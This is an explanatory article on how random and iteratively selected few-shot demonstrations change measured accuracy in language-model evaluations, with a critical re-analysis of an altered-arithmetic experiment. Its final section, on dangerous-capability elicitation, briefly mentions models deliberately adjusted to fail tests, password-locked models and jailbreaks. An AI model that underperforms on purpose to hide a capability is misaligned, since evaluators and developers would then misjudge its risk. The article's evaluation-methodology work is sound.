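# Iteratively Selected and Random Few-Shot Demonstrations in Language-Model Capability Evaluations

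## Demonstrations in prompts and the measurement of capability

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what follows the text it is given, called the prompt. To find out how capable a model is, researchers usually give it questions with known answers and report its accuracy, the share it answers correctly. Many put a few solved examples, called demonstrations or "shots", in the prompt before each question. Changing the demonstrations can change a model's accuracy even if the questions stay the same.

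The evaluator can leave demonstrations out, draw some at random, or search for ones that help. Researchers disagree about whether a score obtained after a search reveals ability that a simpler test misses or overstates what the model can do. For strong models, the choice of method may hardly matter.

### Zero-shot, random and selected prompts

Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, tested models on arithmetic with one rule changed: addition comes before multiplication. Under that rule 3 + 2 * 4 equals 20, because 3 + 2 gives 5 and 5 * 4 gives 20. Ordinary arithmetic gives 11. A prompt for this kind of task, with one demonstration, could look like this:

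```
Work out the expression. Addition comes before multiplication.

Expression: 3 + 2 * 4
Working: 3 + 2 = 5, then 5 * 4 = 20
Answer: 20

Expression: 2 * 1 + 5
Answer:
```

The top line is the instruction, the middle block is the demonstration, and the last two lines are the test question. The right answer is 12, but a model that applies the usual rule will write 7.

Without the middle block, the prompt is zero-shot and contains only an instruction and a question. For a random prompt, the evaluator fills the block with solved expressions drawn from a stock without regard to their effect on accuracy. For a selected prompt, the evaluator chooses the contents for their expected or measured effect. Iterative selection repeats this choice over multiple rounds, each guided by the model's earlier answers or scores. Fioravanti and colleagues, for instance, add expressions that the model has just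 got wrong.

The model's weights, the numerical values that are set in training and determine its output, stay the same in all of these cases. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, does change them. A demonstration affects only the model's response to the prompt that contains it. A difference between a zero-shot score and a score with demonstrations therefore comes from giving the same model different prompts.

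### How few-shot testing spread, and what went wrong

Testing with several demonstrations, or few-shot testing, became common with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Until then, researchers usually fine-tuned a model separately for each task, often on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning, giving it no demonstrations, one, or as many as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

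GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, were harder to interpret. It scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with many. Brown and colleagues argue that a model cannot tell from the passage alone that the answer must be a single, final word, and that fill-in-the-blank examples make this clear. But the zero-shot prompt also used a different format from the others, so the ten-point gain from zero-shot to few-shot combines the effects of demonstrations and format. They also note that a zero-shot test can be "unfairly hard", since even a person may not know what form the answer should take.

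Within a year it was clear that the choice of examples, and even their order, could greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four film-review snippets labelled "Positive" or "Negative" and asked it to label new ones. Changing only the order of the demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. They traced much of the instability to crude biases in the output. The model tended to predict labels that were more frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end. With three positive examples followed by one negative, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. On DBPedia, a task of sorting texts into 14 topics, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the label it had just seen.

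*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four such examples on models of several sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Accuracy often varied less with larger models, though not on every task. A good order for one model did not carry over to another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest version of GPT-2 (GPT-3's predecessor) but 51.6% with the next size down. The choice of examples affected accuracy by a similar amount. *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) drew 30 random sequences of four demonstrations for GPT-2. On TREC, a task of sorting questions into six types, the worst sequence produced 10.0% accuracy, below the 16.7% expected from blind guessing.

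These models are now old, and swings of forty points are not typical of later ones. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5-nano, on topic sorting, general knowledge and mathematics. They tried each of ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy (its typical distance from the mean) was about 2.3 percentage points when they changed the set and 2.0 when they changed the order. Random demonstrations can still make a model perform worse than it does with none. In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) used language models to link software requirements to design documents, and found that some random sets clearly beat the zero-shot prompt while others fell below it.

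### One prompt, the average prompt and the best prompt

If accuracy depends on the demonstrations, then "the accuracy of the model" is an incomplete phrase. Write A(S) for the accuracy that a model would reach over all questions of a given kind when its prompt contains the demonstrations S in a given order. At least three different quantities then go by the name of accuracy:

- A(S) for one particular S, the accuracy under one prompt;
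- the mean of A(S) over random draws of S, the average accuracy;
- the maximum of A(S) over every possible S, the best accuracy that any choice of demonstrations can produce.

Suppose, hypothetically, that only five sets of demonstrations exist and that a model scores 62%, 70%, 71%, 74% and 83% with them. An evaluator who happens to use the first set reports 62%, while the average is 72% and the best is 83%. All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. A company can use the accuracy under one prompt to predict how a product will do if it ships with that prompt. The average is what a user can expect from examples chosen without special care, and it is the natural figure for comparing models when nobody intends to tune the prompt. The best accuracy indicates the limit of what the model can do on the task with demonstrations. Trying to reach that limit is part of elicitation,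 the general name for efforts to make a model show the best performance it is capable of.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, drew much the same distinction for the wording of instructions, not demonstrations. They argue that a developer building one application should compare models using each model's best instruction, while someone developing a language model may care more about how well it performs across many phrasings. The choice affected their rankings. On a benchmark of simple language tasks, models built on LLaMA matched models built on T5 when each had its best instruction, but fell behind on average because they performed poorly with many phrasings.

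The best accuracy is the hardest of the three to measure. A pool of 100 solved examples yields about 94 million ordered sets of four, so evaluators test only some of them. They can report the best set found so far, but its true accuracy may be below the maximum. They can estimate the average much more easily by taking the mean accuracy of a handful of random sets. They can also use the spread of results to report a median or a high percentile, as *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) proposes for prompt templates. Its method estimates such percentiles across 100 templates using about as much compute as testing two.

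A zero-shot score involves no choice of examples, but it still measures accuracy under only one prompt. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 zero-shot set-ups, all of a kind that evaluators use in practice. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the set-up. Such instability depended less on prompt wording than on whether the software read the answer from the model's written output or took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. A comparison between a zero-shot score and a score from selected demonstrations needs to hold the rest of the set-up constant, or it will also reflect differences unrelated to demonstrations.

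### Candidate pool, selection set and held-out test set

Choosing demonstrations and measuring their effect requires solved questions for three purposes. The candidate pool contains the examples that may go into the prompt. Evaluators choose among these examples based on the model's results on the selection set. They use the held-out test set only to measure accuracy, after every decision about the prompt is final.

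Alturayeif and colleagues split their data 4:2:4 into a demonstration pool, a selection set for ranking competing prompts, and a final test set. Other designs merge some of these roles. In the procedure of Fioravanti and colleagues, a single "calibration" set is both pool and selection set, because questions that the model fails become demonstrations. This does not harm the final measurement as long as the test questions are separate.

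When researchers select and test a prompt on the same questions, its score tends to overstate how well it will do on new ones, because part of its lead over other prompts comes from luck on those questions. This excess is known as selection bias. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, note that researchers often search over many prompts and then report either the top score from the search or the same prompt's score on fresh questions. Brown and colleagues did both in the GPT-3 evaluation. When they had separate development and test sets, they tried several numbers of demonstrations on the development set and ran the best number on the test set. They mostly reported development-set results when the test answers were private.

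Li and colleagues give an example of fuller reporting. For each task, they report three test accuracies: the average over up to 128 orders of the demonstrations, the accuracy of the order that did best on up to 1,000 development questions, and the accuracy of the order that did best on the 500 test questions themselves. They call the last figure an oracle. It is an upper limit for the search, and choosing that order requires already knowing the test answers.

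### One set for every question, or a new set for each

Demonstrations can also vary within a single test run. Brown and colleagues drew a new random set for each test question. Fioravanti and colleagues place the same set before every question, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models across many tasks, also reuses the same examples throughout a run.

Two papers may both describe their demonstrations as random and still measure different quantities. A run with one random set estimates A(S) for that set, and the set may be unusually good or bad. A run that draws a new set for each question averages over many sets, so its score directly estimates the average accuracy.

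Selection can also work question by question. *In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as finding a rule that takes a test question and returns *k* examples from the pool. A common rule is to choose the examples most similar in meaning to the question. On 100 questions from a set of real search queries, *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) reports 46.0% exact matches when the prompt held the ten most similar examples and 31.0% when it held the ten least similar. Such a score measures the model together with the rule and the pool. To get the same performance in use, one must keep the pool and search it for each new question, whereas anyone can copy a fixed set of examples as text.

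### The standard error of an accuracy

A test contains a limited number of questions, and another batch of the same kind would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. If every answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy over that whole population, is

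SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where *p* is the accuracy as a fraction and *n* the number of questions. With 200 questions it comes to about 3.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy and 2.8 points at 80%. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so a score of 50% on 200 questions is compatible with anything from about 43% to 57%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

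Comparing two prompts is harder still. If each scores near 50% on a separate batch of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so the gap must approach 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Using the same questions for both helps, because the analyst can compare the answers question by question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. For two typical models near 50%, this pairing lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8. The threshold falls to between 2 and 4 points if each model also answers every problem many times and the analyst averages the results, which removes the noise from a model giving different answers to the same question.

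The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but in some tests they are not. MGSM, for example, repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, and Miller found that accounting for the overlap raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

The formula also leaves out variation due to the choice of demonstrations. When a test uses one fixed set, the standard error describes only the uncertainty about A(S) for that set. An evaluator who wants the average accuracy across sets has to run several random sets and report the spread of their scores, or draw new demonstrations for every question. On 500 questions, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues, the standard error at 50% accuracy is 2.2 points. Sets of equal true quality could differ by nearly that much if the model's answers to individual questions shifted at random from one set to the next, so some of the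 two-point spread they measured may be noise from the test itself. The forty-point swings of 2021 are far too large to be explained by such noise.

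## An experiment with iterative, random and no demonstrations

Fioravanti and colleagues compared zero-shot prompts, random demonstrations and iteratively selected demonstrations on arithmetic in which addition is done before multiplication. They also tested demonstrations selected from problems easier than the test questions. The two main conclusions of their paper, posted in 2025 and published in 2026, are that iterative selection improves on random demonstrations and that some models do better still with the easier ones. The results support the second conclusion much better than the first, although the experiment cannot show why the easier demonstrations helped.

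### The selection loop

The procedure needs a calibration set, which is a list of expressions with known answers. For this task a program can generate as many as it likes. The set of shots starts empty, and the program goes through the expressions in order:

1. It puts the next expression in a prompt, along with every shot gathered so far and the instruction that + has priority over *.
2. It compares the model's answer with the correct one.
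3. If the answer is wrong, it adds the expression to the set of shots, with the correct steps and result. If the answer is right, it adds nothing.

Four rounds could go as follows. The expressions and answers here are invented.

| Round | Shots in prompt | Expression | Correct answer | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | `6 + 1 * 5` | 35 | 11 | added |
| 2 | 1 | `5 + 3 * 1` | 8 | 8 | not added |
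| 3 | 1 | `2 * 3 + 4` | 14 | 14 | not added |
| 4 | 1 | `(2 * 3 + 1) * 2 + 4` | 48 | 20 | added |

In round 1, the model multiplies first, as in ordinary arithmetic, and gets 11. The program stores the expression with the steps 6 + 1 = 7 and 7 * 5 = 35, and this shot appears in every later prompt. In round 4, the model follows the new rule inside the brackets, where 2 * 4 gives 8, but then multiplies first in 8 * 2 + 4. The program stores this expression with the steps 3 + 1 = 4, 2 * 4 = 8, 2 + 4 = 6 and 8 * 6 = 48, so the prompt contains two shots from round 5.

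Real models make this kind of slip. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small models mathematics problems with altered rules, including this one. Some models restated the new rule correctly but still calculated by the usual order of operations.

In round 2, the answer 8 is right under both rules, so the model may have ignored the instruction and still passed the check. In *MatheMagic* (2025), another test with altered arithmetic, ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about 20% of the questions. When models had to infer the rule from examples, their accuracy with zero examples was also about 20%, and excluding those questions reduced it to 0.4% or less. Excluding them made almost no difference when the prompt stated the rule, as the prompts of Fioravanti and colleagues do. Even so, such coincidences could account for part of a weak model's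 zero-shot score of 13% or 15%.

The loop also never tests whether a new shot helps. A failed expression goes into the set even if it makes the prompt worse, so the method depends on failures being good demonstrations, which they are not always. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *The Value of Being Wrong*, built demonstrations for a model that identifies birds in photographs, using images it had earlier classified correctly or incorrectly. For species with enough examples of both kinds, demonstrations using correctly classified images produced 92.4% accuracy, and those using misclassified images produced 83.3%. The failures were valuable because the model had misclassified every image of 77 of the 200 species, so there were no other examples of those species to show. Arithmetic with one altered rule has no obvious equivalent to those 77 species, though some arrangements of brackets may be rare enough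 to be comparable.

The loop is more selective when the model fails less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the models in the study, answered about 14% of the hardest test set correctly with shots in the prompt. At that rate, it would produce ten failures in about twelve expressions, so the selected shots would be nearly the same as the first ten in the list. A model that is right 95% of the time would need about 200 expressions to produce ten failures, and more if the accumulating shots made it more accurate.

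Every selected prompt in the main comparison held exactly ten shots, but Fioravanti and colleagues do not explain how they chose the ten from the accumulated failures or how large the calibration set was, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess. They may have stopped at the tenth failure, or run through the whole set and then kept the first ten, the last ten or a random ten. The choice matters because early failures come from prompts with few shots and probably include many cases where the model simply did not apply the rule, while late failures are problems the model got wrong even with many examples in the prompt. If a model rarely fails on the easy problems, a calibration set of 200 might not have yielded ten failures.

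### Test sets, models and prompts

Fioravanti and colleagues generated five test sets of 200 expressions each and named them db(depth, prob). Depth is the number of levels of brackets, and they describe prob as a measure of the probability that a bracket contains more than one operation. Lower values of prob evidently make the problems harder, because every model's zero-shot accuracy falls from db(2,20) to db(2,10) and again to db(2,6). The easiest set is db(1,6). The result tables label the fifth set db(3,20), although the text of the 2025 version gives its parameters as (3,6).

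The sample prompt in the paper ends with the expression `((3*5+4) + (2 + 9 * 0))`. Under the altered rule, the first bracket is 3 * 9 = 27 and the second is 11 * 0 = 0, for a total of 27. Ordinary arithmetic gives 21. Each step is easy, but keeping to the unfamiliar rule throughout is difficult, and deeper nesting gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

The four models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-chat and DeepSeek-reasoner. Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-reasoner are reasoning models, which write out extended reasoning before they answer. The results are averages of three runs, except for DeepSeek-reasoner, which had only one run in each condition because it was expensive to use.

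Each model took each test in four arms, or experimental conditions:

- zero-shot;
- ten random shots from the same distribution as the test set;
- ten iteratively selected shots from that same distribution;
- ten iteratively selected shots from the distribution of db(1,6), whichever test set the model was taking.

Fioravanti and colleagues settled on ten because accuracy levelled off at about that number. Beyond 50 shots it usually fell.

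They wrote the prompts in two formats. PV1 gives the steps of each worked example as a list in square brackets, and PV2 puts them on separate lines. They ended the prompts with an instruction to think step by step. They also mention a short system prompt with basic information about the task and "basic examples" to enforce a structured answer. If the zero-shot arm included that system prompt too, it was not free of examples, and seeing the answer format may have raised its scores.

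### Accuracy in the four arms

These are the results, in per cent, for the easiest set, the easiest of the two-level sets and the three-level set.

| Test set | Model | Zero-shot | 10 random | 10 iterative | 10 iterative, easier source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| db(1,6) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.5 | 90.5 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| db(1,6) | Flash Thinking | 94.7 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| db(1,6) | DeepSeek-chat | 70.5 | 77.0 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
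| db(1,6) | DeepSeek-reasoner | 95.5 | 80.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
| db(2,20) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.0 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| db(2,20) | Flash Thinking | 74.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 87.0 |
| db(2,20) | DeepSeek-chat | 33.8 | 39.0 | 41.3 | 43.5 |
| db(2,20) | DeepSeek-reasoner | 67.5 | 66.5 | 79.0 | 87.0 |
| db(3,20) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| db(3,20) | Flash Thinking | 44.5 | 45.0 | 46.5 | 58.5 |
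| db(3,20) | DeepSeek-chat | 17.5 | 21.3 | 21.6 | 21.4 |
| db(3,20) | DeepSeek-reasoner | 31.5 | 35.5 | 32.0 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek-reasoner's scores on db(2,20) are the strongest evidence for the method. Random demonstrations did not improve its accuracy, selected ones raised it by more than 12 points, and selected ones from the easier source added another 8. An evaluator who had tried only zero-shot and random prompts would have estimated its accuracy at about 67%, when a different set of ten examples could raise it to 87%.

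Gemini 2.0 Flash shows a more typical pattern on the same test. Random shots raised its accuracy by 13.3 points, selection by a further 0.2 and the easier source by 4.0. Fioravanti and colleagues also credit iterative selection with bringing Flash level with the reasoning model from the same family on db(1,6), at 96.7% against 97.2%. But random shots alone had produced 27 of the 33 points Flash gained over its zero-shot score.

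The paper does not average its results across test sets, so the following averages are calculated from its tables. They leave out db(1,6) because the "easier source" for that test set is no easier than the test itself. That leaves four models on four test sets, or 16 pairs.

| Model | Zero-shot | 10 random | 10 iterative | 10 iterative, easier source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.1 | 26.5 | 26.8 | 29.4 |
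| Flash Thinking | 55.5 | 66.0 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 21.8 | 26.2 | 27.1 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 47.5 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 65.8 |
| All 16 pairs | 36.5 | 42.8 | 44.5 | 49.8 |

Random demonstrations add about 6.3 points to the zero-shot average. Iteratively selecting demonstrations by failure adds a further 1.7 points, and moving to the easier source adds another 5.4. The selection method, which the paper set out to introduce, therefore accounts for about an eighth of the total improvement.

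Even that small gain is unevenly spread. DeepSeek-reasoner accounts for two-thirds of it, and the other three models gained about three-quarters of a point on average. The increase from 66.5% to 79.0% on db(2,20) makes up nearly half of the total. By contrast, demonstrations from the easier source did better than those from the test distribution in 15 of the 16 pairs. The average gain was 8.4 points for the two reasoning models and 2.3 points for the other two.

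Leaving out db(1,6) does make selection look worse. Selected shots beat random ones by an average of 6.4 points on that set, and including it would raise the overall gain from selection to 2.6 points. Some of this gain looks real, since Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 90.5% to 96.7%, a larger difference than chance would usually produce on 200 questions. However, the largest gain on db(1,6) was again DeepSeek-reasoner's. Ten random shots had cut its accuracy from 95.5% to 80.5%, and the selected shots brought it back to 94.0%, no better than with no shots.

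### Differences that chance could explain

The paper gives no paired analysis, so the relevant threshold is the one for two scores near 50% on 200 questions, which is almost 10 points. Of the 16 differences between random and iterative shots, only DeepSeek-reasoner's 12.5-point gap on db(2,20) reaches it, and 11 are smaller than 2 points.

Averaging over the pairs reduces the noise. If every score came from its own independent sample of 200 questions, each average difference between arms would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. The 95% interval for the gain from selection would run from about −0.5 to 3.9 points, which includes zero. The intervals for the gains from random shots (4.2 to 8.5 points) and from the easier source (3.2 to 7.5 points) would be well above zero.

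This calculation is rough. All four arms used the same questions, so a paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals, but the calculation also ignores the variation that comes from which ten shots each prompt held. DeepSeek-reasoner's 66.5% on db(2,20) comes from one run with one random set, which could have been a poor one. A 12.5-point difference between two particular prompts may be real and still be weak evidence about random and selected sets in general. Li and colleagues tried many sets and orders, but this experiment did not. The easier-source results have the same problem. The source was the same for every test, so each model may have faced all four harder tests with the same ten easy shots, in which case the 5.4-point gain rests on as few as four sets.

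On db(1,6), the two iterative arms draw from the same distribution by the same method, so any difference between their scores should be noise. The difference is 1.2 points for DeepSeek-chat and 2.0 for DeepSeek-reasoner. Each of the two Gemini models has the same score and the same reported spread between runs in both arms, which suggests that both columns report a single result. Two comparisons are limited evidence, but most of the supposed gains from selection on the harder tests are also about one or two points.

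The spreads in the tables don't settle the matter either, because they measure only how much the score varied when the same model answered the same 200 questions again. Some of them also look like misprints. In the 2025 version, Flash Thinking's zero-shot accuracy on db(2,10) is given as 0.565 ± 0.28, a spread more than ten times as large as those of its other scores on that set.

### The missing arm

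The easier-source arm differs from the random arm in two ways: its shots are easier, and the loop selected them. The average accuracies on the four harder tests fill three cells of a two-by-two table of shot difficulty and selection method.

| | Same distribution as the test | Easier distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Random shots | 42.8% | not tested |
| Iteratively selected shots | 44.5% | 49.8% |

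The experiment did not test random examples from the easy distribution, so its results cannot separate the effect of easier examples from the effect of selection. If ten random expressions from that distribution had averaged 48%, selection would add less than 2 points whichever source it drew on, and the practical advice would be to use easy examples and skip iterative selection. If they had averaged 43%, easy examples would be no better than others when drawn at random, and almost all of the improvement would depend on finding the easy problems that a model gets wrong.

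There is some reason to believe the second explanation. When a model fails on a three-level expression, it may have made an ordinary slip somewhere in a long calculation, and the altered rule is hard to pick out among the many corrected steps. A failure on a short expression is more likely to come from the altered rule, which the correction shows in two or three lines. If so, selection would work better on easy problems than on hard ones. The large gain on db(1,6) for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where both the random and the selected shots were easy, fits this explanation. Flash Thinking gained nothing from selection on the same set, but it was already at 97.5%.

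Fioravanti and colleagues prefer to explain the result by how easy the shots are. In a longer abstract, they suggest that a model may benefit from clear patterns that it can then apply to more complex tasks. That is plausible, and the result is consistent enough across the harder tests to be worth following up. But the easy shots are also shorter, which leaves less text between the instruction and the question, and the experiment did not vary length separately.

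The abstract also claims "broad applicability" for the method, but the evidence covers one altered rule and four models from two developers. The task is also unusually well suited to the loop, because a program can check every answer and write out the correct steps. In a field where solutions take an expert an hour to write, turning each failure into a demonstration would take much longer.

### The effect of prompt format

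The benefit of the easier shots also depended on how the prompt formatted the steps. Fioravanti and colleagues compared two formats for the Gemini models on db(2,20) and report similar patterns on the other sets. When the steps appeared as a list, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with iterative shots from the test distribution, and the easier shots lowered its accuracy. No kind of shot helped Flash Thinking in that format, and some lowered its accuracy. When the steps appeared on separate lines, every kind of shot helped both models, and the easier ones helped most.

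The main tables report only the separate-lines format for the Gemini family and only the list format for the DeepSeek family. For each family, the reported format had overall zero-shot accuracy at least as high as the other format's. This rule is reasonable and, if anything, slightly favours the zero-shot arm, which benefits from any luck in the choice of format. DeepSeek-reasoner's large gains show that the list format does not always cancel the advantage of easier shots.

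Still, the choice of format greatly affects how to interpret the Gemini results. If the list format had scored slightly higher in the zero-shot tests, the main table would have shown Flash Thinking gaining nothing from demonstrations. Instead, it shows an average improvement of almost 20 points from zero-shot to the easier source. To estimate each arm's best accuracy, an evaluator would have to choose its format separately, using questions outside the test set.

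### Evidence from newer models

The four models date from early 2025 or before, and their successors are far better at arithmetic and at following instructions. No one appears to have published a replication of the four-arm comparison on newer models. Two later studies tested whether models can follow rules that contradict what they learned in training, but neither compared different sets of demonstrations.

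Chen and colleagues took 472 competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark and rewrote each under an altered rule. They tested three small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When training rewarded only correct final answers, the models scored 24 to 36 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 79.2% to 43.6%. Training that rewarded correct intermediate steps reduced its drop to less than 8 points. Training can therefore also reduce the weakness that the selection loop tries to repair with examples, and a newer model may need the examples less.

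Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested larger models in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They asked models to predict a program's result after swapping the meanings of familiar operators, so that + meant subtraction, for instance. The prompt gave the full new rules and one worked example. On short programs written by people, Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 97% to 98%, depending on the notation for the rules, and GPT-5-mini scored 79%. Most of the older or smaller models did very badly. GPT-4o-mini, told to reason step by step, fell from 78% under the normal rules to 2% under the swapped ones in one notation.

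The strong results did not hold on much longer, automatically generated programs, which had a median of 794 lines. On these, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with the usual operator meanings and 26% to 39% with the swapped ones. GPT-5-mini fell from just over 50% to between 14% and 17%. When Thimmaiah and colleagues instead replaced the operators with unfamiliar symbols, accuracy generally fell less. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the conflict with an established habit, as it presumably does when addition comes before multiplication.

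If the same holds for arithmetic, a current model would probably solve nearly everything in db(1,6) and db(2,20) without examples, leaving almost no room for a difference between random and selected shots. A useful replication would need to test longer or more deeply nested expressions, which would make db(1,6) an even easier source relative to the test than it was in the original experiment.

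## The case for reporting accuracy with selected demonstrations

In the arithmetic experiment, changing the ten demonstrations raised DeepSeek-reasoner's accuracy on one test by about 20 points. Cases like this worry people who test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network, because a person who wants that help will try more than one prompt. Many of these testers therefore prefer to report the accuracy a model reaches on new questions with the best demonstrations and other aids they can find.

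### Scores as lower bounds

A model that solves most of a set of new problems under one prompt can solve such problems, even if it does badly under other prompts. Failure is weaker evidence about ability, because the prompt may have been a poor one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound on what a system can do.

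Let A\* be the highest accuracy A(S) over all sets of demonstrations S, including the empty set of a zero-shot prompt. Neither a single A(S) nor an average of them can exceed A\*, so zero-shot accuracy, average accuracy with random demonstrations, and accuracy with a selected set are all lower bounds on A\*. If the search worked, the accuracy with the selected set is the closest of the three to A\*.

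Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards to any model that can answer more than 60% of a set of questions on computer intrusion. A new model scores 45% zero-shot and averages 52% with random demonstrations. With a selected set, it scores 68% on 200 questions not used in the selection. The 95% confidence interval is about 61.5% to 74.5%, so the model very probably exceeds 60% with that prompt. If the evaluator had tested only random demonstrations, they would have correctly reported an average of 52%, and the developer would have released the model without the safeguards.

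Failing a test is some evidence that a model lacks an ability, and it is stronger evidence when the evaluator has tried harder to elicit that ability. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack the ability. With a weak prompt, a model that has it would pass half the time, and a model without it would pass by luck 2% of the time. A pass would then raise the probability of the ability being present from 50% to 96%, while a fail would lower it only to 34%. If better demonstrations raised the pass rate of a model with the ability to 90%, a fail would lower the probability to 9%. This calculation assumes that searching for a better prompt does not also help a model without the ability to pass, which critics of selection dispute.

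*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers definitions that fit this view. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across representative inputs, and it *possesses* the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the capability. For translating single French words into English, an instruction to imitate a professional translator would qualify, but a prompt containing a French-English dictionary would not. Ten solved examples usually seem closer to the instruction than to the dictionary, although how much such examples teach is disputed. Under these definitions it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has found may elicit it.

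### Guidance from METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, turned this reasoning into example guidelines (METR, 2024). The aim is a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work on it. Someone may steal the model and retrain it, and users of a widely available model will try many approaches. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the test. The evaluator therefore uses a set of development tasks to improve the prompt, the tools and the model's training, and then tests the model on a separate set.

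The guidelines sort the failures that remain by how easily someone could fix them:

- "Spurious" failures have little to do with ability. The model refuses to answer, gets a simple format wrong, or lacks a general fact that one line in the prompt could supply.
- "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix.
- "Tradeoffs" have an easy fix for one kind of task that may cause problems on another.

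Even during the final test, an evaluator may fix a spurious failure or count the run as a success, but must still count real failures as failures. Many of the failures that demonstrations fix would count as spurious, such as GPT-3's zero-shot trouble with the form of the answer on LAMBADA.

METR deliberately wrote these rules to err towards higher scores. Evaluators may exclude or repeat runs with spurious failures, but METR treats a significantly lower total afterwards as evidence of gaming. At the end of the evaluation, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to do so. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses. When it published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that the different kinds of failure behave as described.

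Others may later get better performance from a model than even a thorough evaluator did. In a companion report, METR (2024) used agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate roughly how much a modest amount of extra effort could improve performance. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, usually with software tools.) METR suggests adding a safety margin to the measured score to allow for improvements the developer makes before the next evaluation or outsiders make with stolen weights.

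Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) describes a general shortage of good safety evaluations and includes poor elicitation as part of the problem. Apollo, which also tests models for safety, points out that evaluators have no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried" and no way to put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. It compares this problem to finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Developers search for jailbreaks before they release a model, but users have found one within hours or days of almost every recent release, because a small team with limited time cannot try everything the public will.

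The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses few-shot prompts in its routine tests. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe its method for open-ended questions in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. Staff take the demonstrations from a training set (the candidate pool), tune the prompt and other techniques on a validation set (the selection set), and measure the result on a separate held-out test set. The model typically answers each question five times, and the evaluators average the grades.

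They also tune the techniques separately for each model. Some models respond particularly well to few-shot prompting, while others are more sensitive to settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. This makes models harder to compare, because giving them all the same demonstrations may bring one close to its best performance and leave another far below it.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. That range covers elicitation techniques in general, including tools and agent software as well as prompts, so it does not show how much demonstrations contribute. Under the protocol, researchers should set a proper baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data from leaking into the elicitation work, and report techniques that failed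 as well as those that helped.

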